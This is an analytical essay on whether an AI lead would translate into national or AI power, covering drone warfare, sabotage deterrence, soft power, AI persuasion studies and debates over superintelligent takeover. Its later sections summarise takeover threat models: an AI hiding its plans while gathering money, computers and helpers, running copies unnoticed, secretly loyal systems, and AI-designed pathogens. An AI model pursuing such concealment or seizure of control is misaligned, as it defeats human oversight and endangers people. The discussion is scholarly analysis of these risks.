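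Drones have gone through several such cycles. Jack Watling and Nick Reynolds of RUSI, a British defence institute, estimated in February 2025 that 60 to 80% of Ukraine's small attack drones failed to reach their targets, many because of jamming. Drones still accounted for 60 to 70% of the Russian equipment that Ukraine damaged or destroyed. If 70% fail, an army must launch a little over three drones for each one that reaches its target, which it can afford when a drone costs a few hundred dollars.

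Both armies then began to use drones controlled through a thin glass fibre that unwinds behind them, which leaves no radio signal to jam. In early 2025 Russia used them against the road that supplied Ukrainian troops in its Kursk region, and Ukraine withdrew from most of that area in March. Armies responded by hanging nets over roads and hunting the drones' operators. Advantages in this war have often lasted weeks or months, whereas China needed two decades to answer American precision weapons after the Gulf War.

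American strikes on Yemen in 2025 protected American ships but did not achieve their declared aim of reopening the Red Sea route to other countries' ships. The Houthis, an armed movement that controls much of Yemen, had been attacking ships there since late 2023, saying they were acting in support of Palestinians in Gaza. From 15 March the United States hit more than 1,000 targets in about seven weeks. It spent over $1 billion and lost seven large drones, as well as two fighter jets in accidents. On 6 May President Trump announced a truce in which the Houthis agreed to leave American ships alone. They kept firing missiles at Israel, and in July they sank two cargo ships and killed several sailors.

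Other states may also react to a strong power by arming or joining forces against it, which scholars call balancing. One of Russia's stated aims in invading Ukraine in 2022 was to keep NATO from expanding. Finland joined NATO in 2023, which more than doubled the alliance's land border with Russia, and Sweden joined in 2024.

States do not always balance against the strongest power. Few countries allied against the United States after 1991, although it was stronger than any rival. Stephen Walt, a political scientist at Harvard, argues that states balance against threats more than against power, so their response also depends on how they judge a strong state's intentions. A country with a large lead in AI might therefore meet less resistance if others trusted it, but they would have to trust its future governments as well.

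### Sabotage as a deterrent

Two proposals about AI start from the expectation that rivals will respond. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google head Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the AI company Scale AI, argue that no great power would let another gain sole control of superintelligence. Rivals would sabotage the project before it succeeded, by secretly spoiling the training of its AI models, by cyberattack or, as a last resort, by bombing its data centres. Since each state knows this, none would dare make an open bid for dominance. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang call this form of deterrence Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War.

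Hendrycks and colleagues believe this describes the current situation, though keeping it stable would take work. They want governments to agree on which responses are more serious than others, build data centres far from cities, and let rivals see enough of their AI projects to avoid panic.

A threat of sabotage is easier to believe than a nuclear threat, because a state would risk much less by carrying it out. But if a rival is already building the system, the threat has to make the rival stop, which is compellence. A state can also attack without making a threat. Around 2010 the Stuxnet computer worm, widely attributed to the United States and Israel, wrecked about 1,000 of Iran's uranium centrifuges. Iran replaced them and later installed many more.

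Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who writes about AI, doubts in *On MAIM and Superintelligence Strategy* that threatening to sabotage a rival's AI project is as reliable a deterrent as *Superintelligence Strategy* suggests. The threat works only if each government believes that a rival understands what superintelligence means, would notice an attempt to build it, and would risk war to stop it. North Korea correctly gambled that nobody would go that far to stop its nuclear programme. A developer can also restore an AI model from backups, so sabotage might delay the developer by only months.

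Philip Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND paper, uses game theory to show why the United States and China might sabotage each other even though both would grow faster by cooperating. These invented payoffs, with the American one first, show the logic:

| | China holds back | China sabotages |
|---|---|---|
| **United States holds back** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
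| **United States sabotages** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

The United States gains one point by sabotaging, whatever China does, and the same is true for China. Both therefore sabotage and end up with 2 points each, instead of the 3 they would get if both held back. Root finds that the prospect of new "wonder weapons" or a pre-emptive strike makes matters worse, while shared dangers, such as an AI system that nobody controls, could make cooperation possible. If any sabotage raised such a danger and cost both sides 2 points, sabotaging a rival that held back would bring 2 points instead of 4. Holding back would then be better, since it would still bring 3, but only for a state that trusted the other to do the same.

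### Riding out a rival's lead

Another RAND paper, *The AGI Rideout Strategy* (2026) by David Frelinger and Karl Mueller, proposes that the United States prepare to withstand a rival's AI instead of trying to win the race or slow it down. The United States would make its AI industry harder to disrupt and develop ways to counter an enemy's new AI weapons as they appeared. The idea comes from the Cold War, when missiles in submarines and hardened silos could survive a surprise attack and fire back, so neither superpower had much to gain by striking first.

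The two proposals partly conflict. The threat of sabotage deters only if data centres are exposed to attack, and the Rideout strategy would make American ones more resilient. If China did the same, neither side could easily stop the other, and both would depend on their ability to counter what the other built.

Frelinger and Mueller's approach has the advantage of not requiring anyone to detect the right moment to attack. Its protection against sabotage and cyberattacks would also be useful if the expected superintelligence never arrived. Its main weakness is that defenders need time to recognise a new weapon and respond.

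### When there is no time to respond

A lead that grows fast enough might not give rivals that time. Suppose a rival can copy any advance in six months. At technology's usual pace, it stays half a year behind. If AI speeds up research tenfold, the same six-month delay leaves it five years behind by today's standards. Mowshowitz points to AI that builds better AI, perhaps extremely fast, as the most obvious route to a dominant position. A government unsure of what it was seeing could miss its chance to act while still debating whether to do so.

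The calculation assumes that only the leader's research speeds up. A rival with AI nearly as good could also find countermeasures faster, and jamming a weapon is often easier than inventing one.

Rivals with nuclear weapons already have part of their response in place. A leader that wanted to dominate Russia or China would have to be confident of destroying or intercepting nearly all of their missiles, including those on submarines. Hendrycks and colleagues list ways AI might make that possible, such as sensors that reveal submarines, better tracking of mobile launchers, and missile defences. The leader could lose several cities if it made a mistake, and it could not test the whole plan in advance.

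Speed also matters only if the leader uses its advantage before others catch up. Hendrycks and colleagues recall that the philosopher Bertrand Russell, usually a pacifist, proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union to stop its rise. The United States could have attacked for four years without facing nuclear retaliation, but chose not to.

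## From attraction and persuasion to changed policy

An army that can stop an invasion may not help win people over. Baldwin remarked that deterring other countries from attacking one's homeland is different from winning "the hearts and minds of the people" in a distant one. In 1990 Joseph Nye coined the term "soft power" for the ability to get what one wants by attraction, without force or payment.

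### Where soft power comes from

Nye names three resources that can attract other countries: culture, political values and foreign policies. Culture helps only where people like it, values help only if the country lives up to them, and policies help only if others consider them legitimate. The photographs of American guards abusing Iraqi prisoners at Abu Ghraib in 2004 probably did more harm because the United States had promised Iraqis human rights.

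Governments control only some of these resources. Film studios and universities produce much of a country's appeal, and in a free country the foreign ministry does not direct them. Nye (2019), in *Soft Power and the Public Diplomacy Revisited*, includes civil society and self-criticism among the sources of soft power. A government that silences its critics to improve its image abroad may therefore damage that image.

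Nye accepts that soft power is rarely enough on its own, but he thinks it can multiply the effect of force and payment. For example, a state that wants an air base abroad can offer rent and protection, and the host government will find it easier to accept if its voters like that state.

Nye treated power conversion as a capacity that some countries have more of than others, just as some card players win with weak hands. Baldwin distrusted that explanation, but Nye also thought that the value of a resource depends on the context.

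### Attraction, persuasion and agenda-setting

Nye placed kinds of influence on a scale from command to co-option, in the order coercion, payment, agenda-setting and attraction. Soft power also includes persuasion by argument, which people often mistake for the whole of it.

Suppose state A wants state B to ban a pesticide. If B's officials admire A's environmental record and copy its laws, A has succeeded by attraction, perhaps without asking. If A's scientists show B's officials evidence that the pesticide kills bees, A has used persuasion. If A hosts the treaty talks and offers two drafts that both contain the ban, it has set the agenda. B may then sign even if no one there has changed their mind, so an opinion poll would miss A's influence.

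Deception is harder to classify as coercion or voluntary choice, because someone who acts on a false story has not been threatened but has not chosen freely either. Nye (2021), in *Soft power*, discusses this distinction using the idea of sharp power, which usually means the deceptive or manipulative use of information against another country.

### Is soft power only another name for success?

Critics complain that analysts infer soft power from its supposed results. If one country gets another to do what it wants without threats or payment, the analysts credit soft power. If the other country refuses, they say the first lacked soft power or used it badly. No event could then count against the theory. Inferring a nation's will from the wars it had won had the same problem.

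Nye has said that soft power was essential in winning the Cold War. One piece of evidence is Alexander Yakovlev, who spent a year at Columbia University in the late 1950s and later helped Mikhail Gorbachev design his reforms. But looking only at successes leaves out people like Sayyid Qutb, an Egyptian writer who studied in Colorado a decade earlier, went home disgusted by American life and became a leading Islamist thinker.

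Nye replied in his 2004 book *Soft Power* by separating two questions. Polls and focus groups can show, before anyone knows the outcome, whether a resource attracts people. Whether the attraction then produces the desired policy has to be judged case by case. This answers the charge of circularity for attraction but helps less with policy, because hindsight distorts judgments most when they are made about individual cases afterwards. A better test is to measure opinion first and then check what governments did.

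### The path from a message to a policy

To change policy, a message aimed at a foreign public has to reach people and change their opinions, and the change has to last until they can act on it. They then have to vote or put pressure on their government, and officials have to respond. In one hypothetical example, a state uses a chatbot to win support for an air base in a country with ten million adults.

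| Step | Share who get through | People left |
|---|---|---|
| See an advertisement for the chatbot | 60% | 6,000,000 |
| Start a conversation | 1% | 60,000 |
| Change their mind | 10% | 6,000 |
| Still hold the new view at the election | 40% | 2,400 |
| Let it decide their vote, or write to a politician | 25% | 600 |

A government would probably ignore 600 people out of ten million, but a few hundred votes can sometimes decide an election. George W. Bush won Florida, and with it the presidency, by 537 votes in 2000.

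If the chatbot were twice as persuasive, 1,200 people would be left at the end. If 10% of those who saw the advertisement started a conversation, instead of 1%, 6,000 would be left. The state would gain more by getting more people to start conversations than by improving the chatbot.

### Getting people to listen

The 1% in the example is close to the rate in a real experiment. Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, advertised a political chatbot on Meta's platforms and offered people a dollar to talk to it. The advertisement reached 8,253 users and led to 73 conversations (0.9%) in which the user made at least two statements. At that rate, reaching 130 million American adults would produce about 57,000 votes.

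They also ran two survey experiments with 10,417 people and found chatbots about as persuasive as campaign videos. Including the cost of finding an audience, they estimated that a chatbot would cost $48 to $74 for each voter it persuaded, compared with $100 for video advertising. This estimate favors chatbots because it assumes they would work as well in a real campaign as in the experiment, while advertisements would keep only 1% of their effect. That was the lowest guess among the 12 experts surveyed. At the median guess of 14%, advertising would cost about $7 a voter, much less than the chatbot.

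### Changing minds

Once people are talking to an AI, it can shift their opinions. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) assigned 76,977 British adults either to talk to one of 19 AI models or to a control group that had no persuasive conversation. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100 before and after. The most persuasive standard model, a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o, shifted their ratings by nearly 12 points. Conversations were 41 to 52% more persuasive than a 200-word written message.

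The most persuasive strategy was to supply many facts and apparent facts. Tailoring the argument to the individual, which many people had feared, added less than one point. Training mattered more than model size. The researchers predicted that a model built with ten times the computing power would be 1.6 points more persuasive, but two versions of GPT-4o of about the same size differed by 3.5 points. The most persuasive models and instructions also tended to produce more false claims. When the researchers combined everything that worked, they estimated an effect of 15.9 points, with about 30% of claims inaccurate.

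*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, first released in June 2026) compared AI with expert human persuaders, who could win prizes of up to £1,000. Members of the British public each discussed one of ten policies by text with a person or an AI system, without being told which.

| Human persuaders | Points by which they moved opinion | AI's lead over them |
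|---|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters, including four world champions | 8.3 | 4.6 |

The debaters had chosen the issues and spent about eight paid hours preparing. The researchers then gave 43 of them another eight hours with a tool that showed what the AI would have written at any point in their earlier conversations. Those 43 still trailed the AI by 4.1 points.

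The AI lost its lead over the coached debaters when the researchers limited it to roughly the debaters' length and speed. It normally sent about 294 words almost instantly, while a debater sent 54 after a minute and a half. Under the limits, it made about 12 checkable claims in each conversation instead of 37, and across the experiments the number of claims predicted the size of the persuasive effect. False claims persuaded about as well as true ones, and participants could hardly tell them apart. The AI's advantage seems to come more from volume than from insight into people, so it might shrink in a spoken meeting, where listeners can't take in 300 words at once.

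### How long the change lasts

In the 2025 study, between 36 and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. In September 2026, the researchers asked 2,782 participants in the 2026 study for their opinions again, mostly about ten months after the conversation. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero.

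AI was therefore still ahead, but by only 1.5 points. A campaign that talked to voters in the last week before an election would lose much less of the effect than one that sought a lasting alliance. Nobody knows yet whether the effects of repeated conversations would add up or whether each would fade in the same way.

### Moving people to act

People who change their opinion may still not act on it. In the last of the 2026 experiments, participants talked to an AI system or to canvassers from a British fundraising firm that had raised money for Save the Children for seven years. They could then give the charity any part of a £1 bonus. Compared with a conversation on an unrelated subject, canvassers raised the average gift by 6.6 pence and AI raised it by 21.3 pence. When the researchers offered a new bonus about four and a half months later, neither had a detectable effect on giving.

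In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) asked participants to sign real petitions with their names and email addresses. AI conversations raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another. But the versions of the AI that changed opinions most did not get the most signatures. Instructing the AI to supply facts about the issue, which was among the best strategies for changing opinions, produced the smallest rise in signatures of the eight strategies they compared.

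This seems to be because opinions changed mostly among people who had not supported the cause, while signatures rose mostly among those who already did. A campaign that wants action can therefore skip the hard work of changing minds and look for sympathisers who have not yet acted. In the air-base example, the state might do better by getting existing supporters to write letters, but only if it has enough supporters.

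### What paid audiences cannot show

Nearly all the people in these experiments had signed up for paid research and agreed to listen. The median policy conversation with debaters, canvassers or AI lasted 14 minutes. Chen and colleagues compared transcripts and found that paid survey participants were more persuadable, or more willing to engage, than people recruited through the Meta advertisements.

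No one argued for the other side, either. In an election each party can have a chatbot, and their effects may partly cancel out. The participants also gave away a small bonus they had just received, which is easier than giving up a month's wages or voting against a party they have supported for 30 years. The human persuaders were strangers, and a friend or family doctor might do much better.

The experiments may, however, overstate how hard it is for some actors to reach people. Hundreds of millions of people already talk to chatbots every week, some of them about politics. A company that runs a chatbot does not need to advertise for an audience. It could influence opinion by choosing which positions its model argues for, although users who noticed might leave.

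### From opinion to policy

Research on the later steps is older and does not cover AI. *In Search of Soft Power* (Goldsmith and Horiuchi, 2012) compares what the publics of 58 countries thought of American foreign policy with what their governments did in 2003. After allowing for military and economic influences, Goldsmith and Horiuchi found that public opinion had a large effect on whether governments committed troops to the war in Iraq, but small effects on policy towards the International Criminal Court and on votes in the UN General Assembly. They conclude that foreign opinion matters when the public cares about the issue, and few voters follow UN votes.

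Turkey illustrates their result. In March 2003 the United States wanted to invade Iraq partly from Turkish territory, and offered Turkey billions of dollars in aid. Polls showed that the great majority of Turks opposed the war. Parliament voted 264 to 250 in favour, but 19 members abstained, and the motion fell three votes short of the majority it needed. Spain shows the limits of the result, because its government supported the invasion and sent troops although about nine in ten Spaniards were opposed. Voters removed that government a year later, days after the Madrid train bombings, and the next one brought the troops home.

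A correlation across 58 countries cannot prove that opinion caused the decisions. Leaders who wanted to join the war probably persuaded their voters to support it, and governments with close ties to Washington may already have had friendlier publics. But the same influences would also apply to UN votes, where the effect was small.

Governments also have trouble improving opinion deliberately. Good Authority, a political science site, quotes another paper by Goldsmith and Horiuchi, which used surveys in 61 countries from 2001 to 2006 to study visits by senior American leaders. The visits greatly improved views of American foreign policy at first. The effect weakened once the war in Iraq began, and some later visits may have made opinion worse. In a talk described in the USC Center on Public Diplomacy's *Global Public Opinion, US Foreign Policy and Public Diplomacy*, Goldsmith and Horiuchi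 said that soft power depends on the credibility of the state sending the message.

A country's reputation may influence private buyers more easily than governments. The economist Andrew Rose matched trade figures with annual BBC polls that asked people whether particular countries had a positive or negative influence on the world. Holding other things constant, he estimated that a 1% rise in a country's net approval among people in another country was associated with about 0.8% more exports to that country. Some of the link may run the other way, since people may come to like a country because they buy its products. Higher exports also don't mean that another government has changed its policy.

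Governments do not always follow changes in public opinion. In 1983 Benjamin Page and Robert Shapiro published a study of 357 cases, from 1935 to 1979, in which American opinion had moved by at least six percentage points. Policy moved the same way in 43% of them, the opposite way in 22%, and not at all in 33%. A six-point shift would be hard to achieve through AI persuasion. If every voter in a country had one conversation like those in the 2026 experiments, and the effects faded in the same way, opinion ten months later would have moved by about two points.

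Later work found less public influence on policy. In 2014 Martin Gilens and Page examined 1,779 proposed changes in American policy between 1981 and 2002. After accounting for what affluent citizens and organised interest groups wanted, they found that the average citizen's views had almost no effect of their own. Critics answered that average and affluent citizens agree on most issues, so their influence is hard to separate. On foreign policy, Lawrence Jacobs and Page had found in 2005 that American officials' views followed those of business leaders and experts much more closely than those of the public.

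### Persuading the few who decide

If officials listen mostly to a small circle, a persuader can approach that circle instead of the public. In *The Future of Power* (2011), Nye distinguished a direct route, in which a country attracts another country's leaders, from an indirect one, in which it attracts the public, whose attitudes make it easier or harder for those leaders to cooperate.

Nye's example of the direct route is Frederick the Great of Prussia, who was close to defeat in 1762 when the Russian empress died. Her successor, Peter III, idolised Frederick. He took Russia out of the war and returned the land it had conquered. Russia's policy changed within months because its new ruler admired Frederick, but Frederick had done nothing to put him on the throne. Peter's wife, Catherine, overthrew him that summer. She kept the peace but cancelled the alliance he had made with Prussia.

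Suppose a committee of nine opposes a proposal by five votes to four, and a persuader has a 10% chance of changing the mind of each opponent. If the chances are independent, the probability that at least one switches and reverses the vote is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%. In the air base example, by contrast, a 10% chance of changing each mind won over only 6,000 people in a country of ten million. The 41% figure holds only if nobody is trying to persuade the proposal's four supporters to switch, which is unlikely when the decision matters.

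Some evidence suggests that information can change what officials do. In an experiment with Brazilian municipalities, Jonas Hjort and three colleagues told randomly selected mayors about research showing that reminder letters lead more people to pay their taxes. Their municipalities were about 10 percentage points more likely to send such letters. The policy was cheap, and few mayors object to collecting more of the tax that people already owe. A minister deciding whether to break with an ally has more to lose and probably answers to a party and a cabinet.

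None of the AI experiments used officials as the audience. In the 2026 study, the AI's lead over human persuaders was 5.4 points among people who knew more about the issue and 7.0 among those who knew less. Officials usually know a good deal about their subject. Unlike the participants, they also have staff who can check a claim and colleagues with an interest in exposing a false one.

Checking can still fail when officials want to believe what they hear. An Iraqi defector code-named Curveball told German interrogators that Iraq had mobile biological weapons laboratories. Colin Powell repeated the claim in his speech to the UN Security Council in February 2003, although some intelligence officers had doubted Curveball. In 2011, Curveball admitted that he had made it up. He had needed to convince only a handful of people, and the government that relied on him was already preparing for war.

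## Whether superior cognition would become control

An actor that thinks better than everyone else could persuade people, earn money, break into computers or invent weapons. People who expect superior thinking to bring control over the world stress that only one of these methods has to work.

### The case for control

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom described how an AI system with few resources might take over. It learns to improve itself, works out a plan and hides it. It behaves as people expect while it gathers money, computers and helpers, and acts openly only once nobody can stop it. He included a scenario by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky in which a system with only an internet connection designs proteins and orders the DNA for them from commercial laboratories. It then gets one person to mix the vials, through payment or trickery, and the mixture forms tiny machines that build better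 ones.

In *From AGI to Superintelligence*, part of *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner expects hundreds of millions of AI chips by the end of the decade, enough to run billions of AI systems that think far faster than people and learn from one another's experience. He thinks even a small number of them, without robots, could hack elections and military systems, win over generals, or design a pathogen and pay somebody in bitcoin to make it.

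Aschenbrenner used to think that AI's inability to do physical work would hold it back. He now considers robotics mainly a software problem, which AI researchers could solve. People would work in the factories under AI direction until robots replaced them. He estimates that it would take a few years to test robots in the real world and build enough of them to start.

Having many possible plans makes the case stronger. Suppose a system has ten independent plans, each with a 5% chance of success. The chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%, and defenders have to block all ten, including any they have not thought of. But such plans usually share some steps. If all ten require the system to keep its chips running once people suspect it, and it has a 10% chance of managing that, its overall chance of success cannot exceed 10%, however many plans it has. A failed attempt may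 also put people on guard against the next one.

Bostrom and Aschenbrenner between them treat every step from resources to outcomes as something that enough thinking can solve:

| Step | How thinking is supposed to solve it |
|---|---|
| Holding resources | Earn, steal or invent whatever is missing |
| Having something left over | Run copies that need electricity but no food, schools or pensions |
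| Suiting the contest | Move the same system from research to hacking to negotiation |
| Organising | Use copies that share what they learn, and robots that follow instructions |
| Getting the response it wants | Persuade or deceive opponents, or act before they can react |

### Why the better player can lose

Bostrom used chess as one example of software overtaking people. Understanding AI's *Why I'm not afraid of superintelligent AI taking over the world* gives the best chess program a rating of 3545 and the best human player 2839. By the usual rating formula, the program would score about 98% of the points in a long match. But an inexperienced player could still beat the program if it started with only its king and pawns, according to The Intrinsic Perspective's *Superintelligence faces a no-win scenario*.

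An AI system trying to take over would also start with few resources, but it could acquire more along the way, as Cortés did. The chess example therefore shows only that skill needs some resources to start with. The blog Windows on Theory points out that people could respond with AI tools of their own. That would help only while the tools did what their users wanted.

In a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), the political scientist James Fearon compares debates about superintelligence to Calvinball, a comic-strip game whose players make up the rules as they go. If one side can credit AI with any ability that physics allows, the other side can never win the argument. He prefers to ask what even a superintelligence could not do. For example, it could not predict a coin toss in a private room, because it would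 lack the information. An opponent therefore could not predict a general's line of attack if he chose it by tossing coins, at least until he gives the order.

Weisiger (2025), in *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence*, applies the same reasoning to war in general. If an attacker chooses one of five roads at random and the defender can guard only one, the defender will guess right a fifth of the time, however clever it is. To do better, it needs more troops or earlier warning.

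Outwitting a strong enemy also usually involves a gamble. In 1940 Germany drew French and British forces into the Low Countries and sent its main attack through the Ardennes. If the Allied generals had understood the plan sooner, they could have cut off the advancing army and surrounded it. Weisiger thinks AGI might find the best gamble available, but that the plan could still fail.

Weisiger thinks prepared defences limit what even a perfect planner could achieve. An AGI that could simulate a battle accurately might find the best route through troops who hide, spread out and give up ground slowly, but that route would be "far from free". Acting faster than humans would help, especially with drone swarms, but the enemy would then aim its weapons and jamming at the drones, and few would last long. The army would have to replace them constantly, so its factories would limit how fast it could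 fight.

Aschenbrenner's answer is that robots could build the factories. He and Weisiger therefore disagree less about tactics than about how quickly machines could multiply.

Fearon adds that even a brilliant design for a drone swarm depends on thousands of small decisions by people who want different things and withhold information. Combining people's wishes also has mathematical limits. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no voting rule can always turn individual rankings into a group ranking while meeting a short list of reasonable conditions, so even a much more intelligent planner could not find one. But a ruler who ignored other people's wishes would not need such a rule.

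### Authority and trust

In *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) objects to defining intelligence as the ability to achieve one's goals in many settings. By that definition, he writes, Stalin was the most intelligent person who ever lived. If intelligence instead means skill with abstract ideas, the most powerful people are not the most intelligent. Patel thinks power comes mostly from the authority and trust that get large numbers of people to work with you. In his view, Donald Trump is powerful because hundreds of millions of people consider the government he leads legitimate.

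Patel accepts that an AI system could have a politician's skills and drives. But he argues that companies are making AI smarter by training it on tasks such as coding, which he thinks have little to do with power.

One of Patel's examples supports the view that superior cognition would become control. Richard Trevithick, who invented the high-pressure steam engine, died in poverty, but Britain had many people like him, and they helped it build a global empire. In this case, intelligence brought power to the country rather than the inventor. A company that runs ten thousand copies of a good engineer resembles Britain more than it resembles Trevithick. Patel expects automated firms to outcompete everyone else, but through ordinary commercial means rather than because a single AI outthinks the world.

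Readers who replied to the essay made similar points. One wrote that a single AI system is already a collective, since it can copy itself and share memories. Another imagined thousands of copies of a system that combined a physicist's understanding with a politician's feel for people, all pursuing the same goals. A third compared the gap between people and superintelligence to the gap between lions and people, and doubted that we can learn much about either from differences in power between humans.

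Another reader argued that AI has an advantage in trust because it can talk to everyone individually. A human candidate who spent ten minutes with each of 160 million voters would need about 3,000 years of talking nonstop. But voters would have to want to talk to the AI, and in the experiments on AI persuasion, few people who saw an advertisement for a chatbot started a conversation with it.

Besides its engineers, Britain had coal, ships and a government that could collect taxes. Ten thousand copies of an engineer do not provide those other resources.

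### Limits outside the machine

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2025), in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, argue that such outside conditions usually decide how much AI can do. Companies have to build products from a new model, people have to learn to use them, and organisations and laws may have to change. Each stage can only happen so fast. Air traffic control, for example, still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology, although the costs of keeping it are obvious. An AI system cannot remove these limits by improving its own design. According to the essay *Existential and/or Normal Technology*, people who fear superintelligence expect a more capable model to be more powerful, while Narayanan and Kapoor do not take that for granted.

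Narayanan and Kapoor write that many of the limits on AI's power "are (and should be)" outside the systems, which is partly a recommendation. These limits hold only if people maintain them, and a firm that gives an AI system control of its bank account has removed one. *AI is Not Normal Technology* also objects that gradual early effects would not show that AI will keep behaving like earlier technologies.

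Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, took a middle position in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. He proposes asking how much being smarter helps with a given task, and how soon. His example is an air force that has run out of planes, which gains little from more pilots. The limits he lists on what intelligence can do include the speed of the physical world, missing data and rules that people have made. He expects these limits to be strict at first and then loosen, for example when researchers invent a laboratory test that replaces slow animal experiments. In the earlier example of cognition and its complements, K would be fixed at first and grow later.

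Critics have challenged Amodei's account of bottlenecks from both directions. In *Dario Amodei on AI and the optimistic scenario* (2024), on Marginal Revolution, the economist Tyler Cowen expected slower progress because he thought human and institutional constraints would be more limiting than Amodei did. The LessWrong post *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace* doubted that anyone could be confident that a bottleneck could not be bypassed.

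Amodei was writing mostly about benefits such as new medicines, which patients, doctors and regulators all want. His expectation that the limits will loosen is harder to apply to a struggle for power, because people who stood to lose control would try to keep the limits in place. He does not treat diminishing returns as a reason to relax. *On the Adolescence of Technology* discusses his later essay on the dangers.

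### A government with superior AI

A government starts with more than a company or an AI system does. It has territory, taxes, courts, police and usually the public's acceptance of its right to rule. It may lack the AI, because companies own most of the computing power, but it can buy, regulate or seize that computing power.

When a government deals with other states, the first obstacle is likely to be how its opponents respond. Fearon's example is North Korea, which has less than half of South Korea's population and 7% of the United States'. Its nuclear weapons make it quite secure against invasion, and a vastly larger American arsenal has not forced it to give them up. Fearon compares war between major powers before 1945 to a wrestling match, in which size and strength usually decide the result. A conflict between nuclear states is more like an auction, in which each side bids by accepting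 a higher risk of nuclear war, so the side that cares more can outbid a stronger one.

In *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner replies that millions of mouse-sized drones could find and sabotage an enemy's nuclear forces. Fearon answers that a threatened state could hide its warheads in new places, or smuggle small ones into the attacker's country in advance. He admits he has no answer to an AI that could control people's minds, but considers such an AI fanciful.

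Nuclear weapons do not protect citizens from their own government. Organisation is the harder step at home, because a ruler needs soldiers, police and officials to obey. When hardliners tried to seize power in Moscow in August 1991, officers of the KGB's elite unit refused to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup collapsed within three days. Aschenbrenner fears that a dictator could replace people who might refuse orders with robots programmed to obey perfectly.

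Legislatures might pay for those robots for ordinary reasons, such as saving money or soldiers' lives. A government would need less from others than a company or an AI system would, because the public has already given it the right to use force.

### A company

A leading AI company has models, chips that it owns or rents, a great deal of money, and perhaps hundreds of millions of users, but no police or army. Its resources have limited fungibility, meaning that money and technical skill do not easily turn into the right to give orders. The government it operates under can also tax it, break it up or take over its data centres. If Patel is right that automated firms will win in the market, their owners will be very rich but will still command only their own staff and machines.

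Companies have ruled territory before. In 1765, after losing a war, the Mughal emperor granted the English East India Company the right to collect taxes in Bengal. The revenue helped pay for an army that grew to more than 200,000 men, mostly Indian, and the company came to govern much of India. Its skill at war and finance mattered, but the emperor's grant gave it the income of a state. In 1858 the British Parliament, on which the company's charter depended, took away its territories.

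A government could hand over authority to an AI company in a similar way, by letting the company's systems run its tax office, its computer networks or its air defences. This is ordinary outsourcing as long as the government can change suppliers. Fearon cites a warning by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of Forethought about AI systems that are secretly loyal to one person. If an army relied on such systems, the government would have unknowingly given away its means of resisting a coup.

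### An AI system with its own aims

An AI system pursuing its own aims owns nothing, and people can switch off the chips it runs on. It is therefore most likely to fail at the first step, acquiring and keeping resources.

An AI would probably find it easier to get money than to keep ten thousand copies of itself running in somebody's data centre without the owner noticing. Aschenbrenner's 2024 figures imply that a copy producing text at about the speed of human thought costs 18 cents an hour to run, or about $16 million a year for ten thousand copies. In February 2025, hackers whom the FBI linked to North Korea stole about $1.5 billion from a cryptocurrency exchange, enough to pay that bill for decades.

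People may, however, give the system what it lacks, so it may not need to steal anything. A firm that lets AI act without checking every decision can move faster than one that checks, and a competitor may then feel it has to do the same. People acting in their own interest could give a useful AI system passwords, budgets and control of machinery. Kokotajlo's AI advisers end up in charge in much the same way.

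Delegation becomes control when people can no longer reverse it. A firm can cancel an AI system's access if its staff can take over the work immediately. If the staff left years ago and every other supplier sells copies of the same model, the firm may have to choose between keeping the system and closing down. Having several unrelated AI systems would help, unless they cooperated with one another.

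### Gaining control, keeping it and causing damage

Surprise may be enough to gain control, because opponents have had no time to adapt. Keeping control requires an actor to keep finding supplies, making people obey and responding to whatever its opponents invent. Weisiger points out that the United States failed to impose its preferred governments on Afghanistan and Iraq for reasons other than a lack of military strength. He doubts that any message could persuade people to act against their core interests, and thinks they might resist more stubbornly if they suspected that friendly messages came from an enemy's AI.

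These obstacles matter to a ruler who needs people's cooperation. Aschenbrenner thinks superintelligence could make a dictatorship permanent, because machines would do the policing and assess every citizen for dissent. An actor whose robots also mined, built and repaired everything could ignore the population, or get rid of it. Much of what Patel says about trust and Weisiger says about occupation would then no longer apply. As long as people still do the physical work, a ruler has to take account of their ability to refuse.

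Destruction requires the fewest steps, because an attacker does not need anyone's trust or obedience. Fearon therefore worries more about AI helping individuals and small groups make weapons of mass destruction than about one state becoming dominant. He writes that if everyone could make and release a deadly, contagious pathogen, more than one of the world's 8 billion people would try.

Practical skill still matters. The Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo had trained chemists and hundreds of millions of dollars when it attacked the Tokyo subway with the nerve gas sarin in 1995. But the sarin was impure, and members spread it by piercing plastic bags with umbrella tips. At least 13 people died, far fewer than a purer and better dispersed gas could have killed. Good advice from an AI system might have corrected both mistakes. Even a much deadlier attack would not have given the sect control of Japan,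 and police arrested its leader within two months.

An actor that can cause damage can still deter others from acting against it, as North Korea does with its weapons. An AI system would have a reason not to cause damage while it depended on people for electricity and repairs, but it would lose that reason once robots could do that work.

### What would count as evidence

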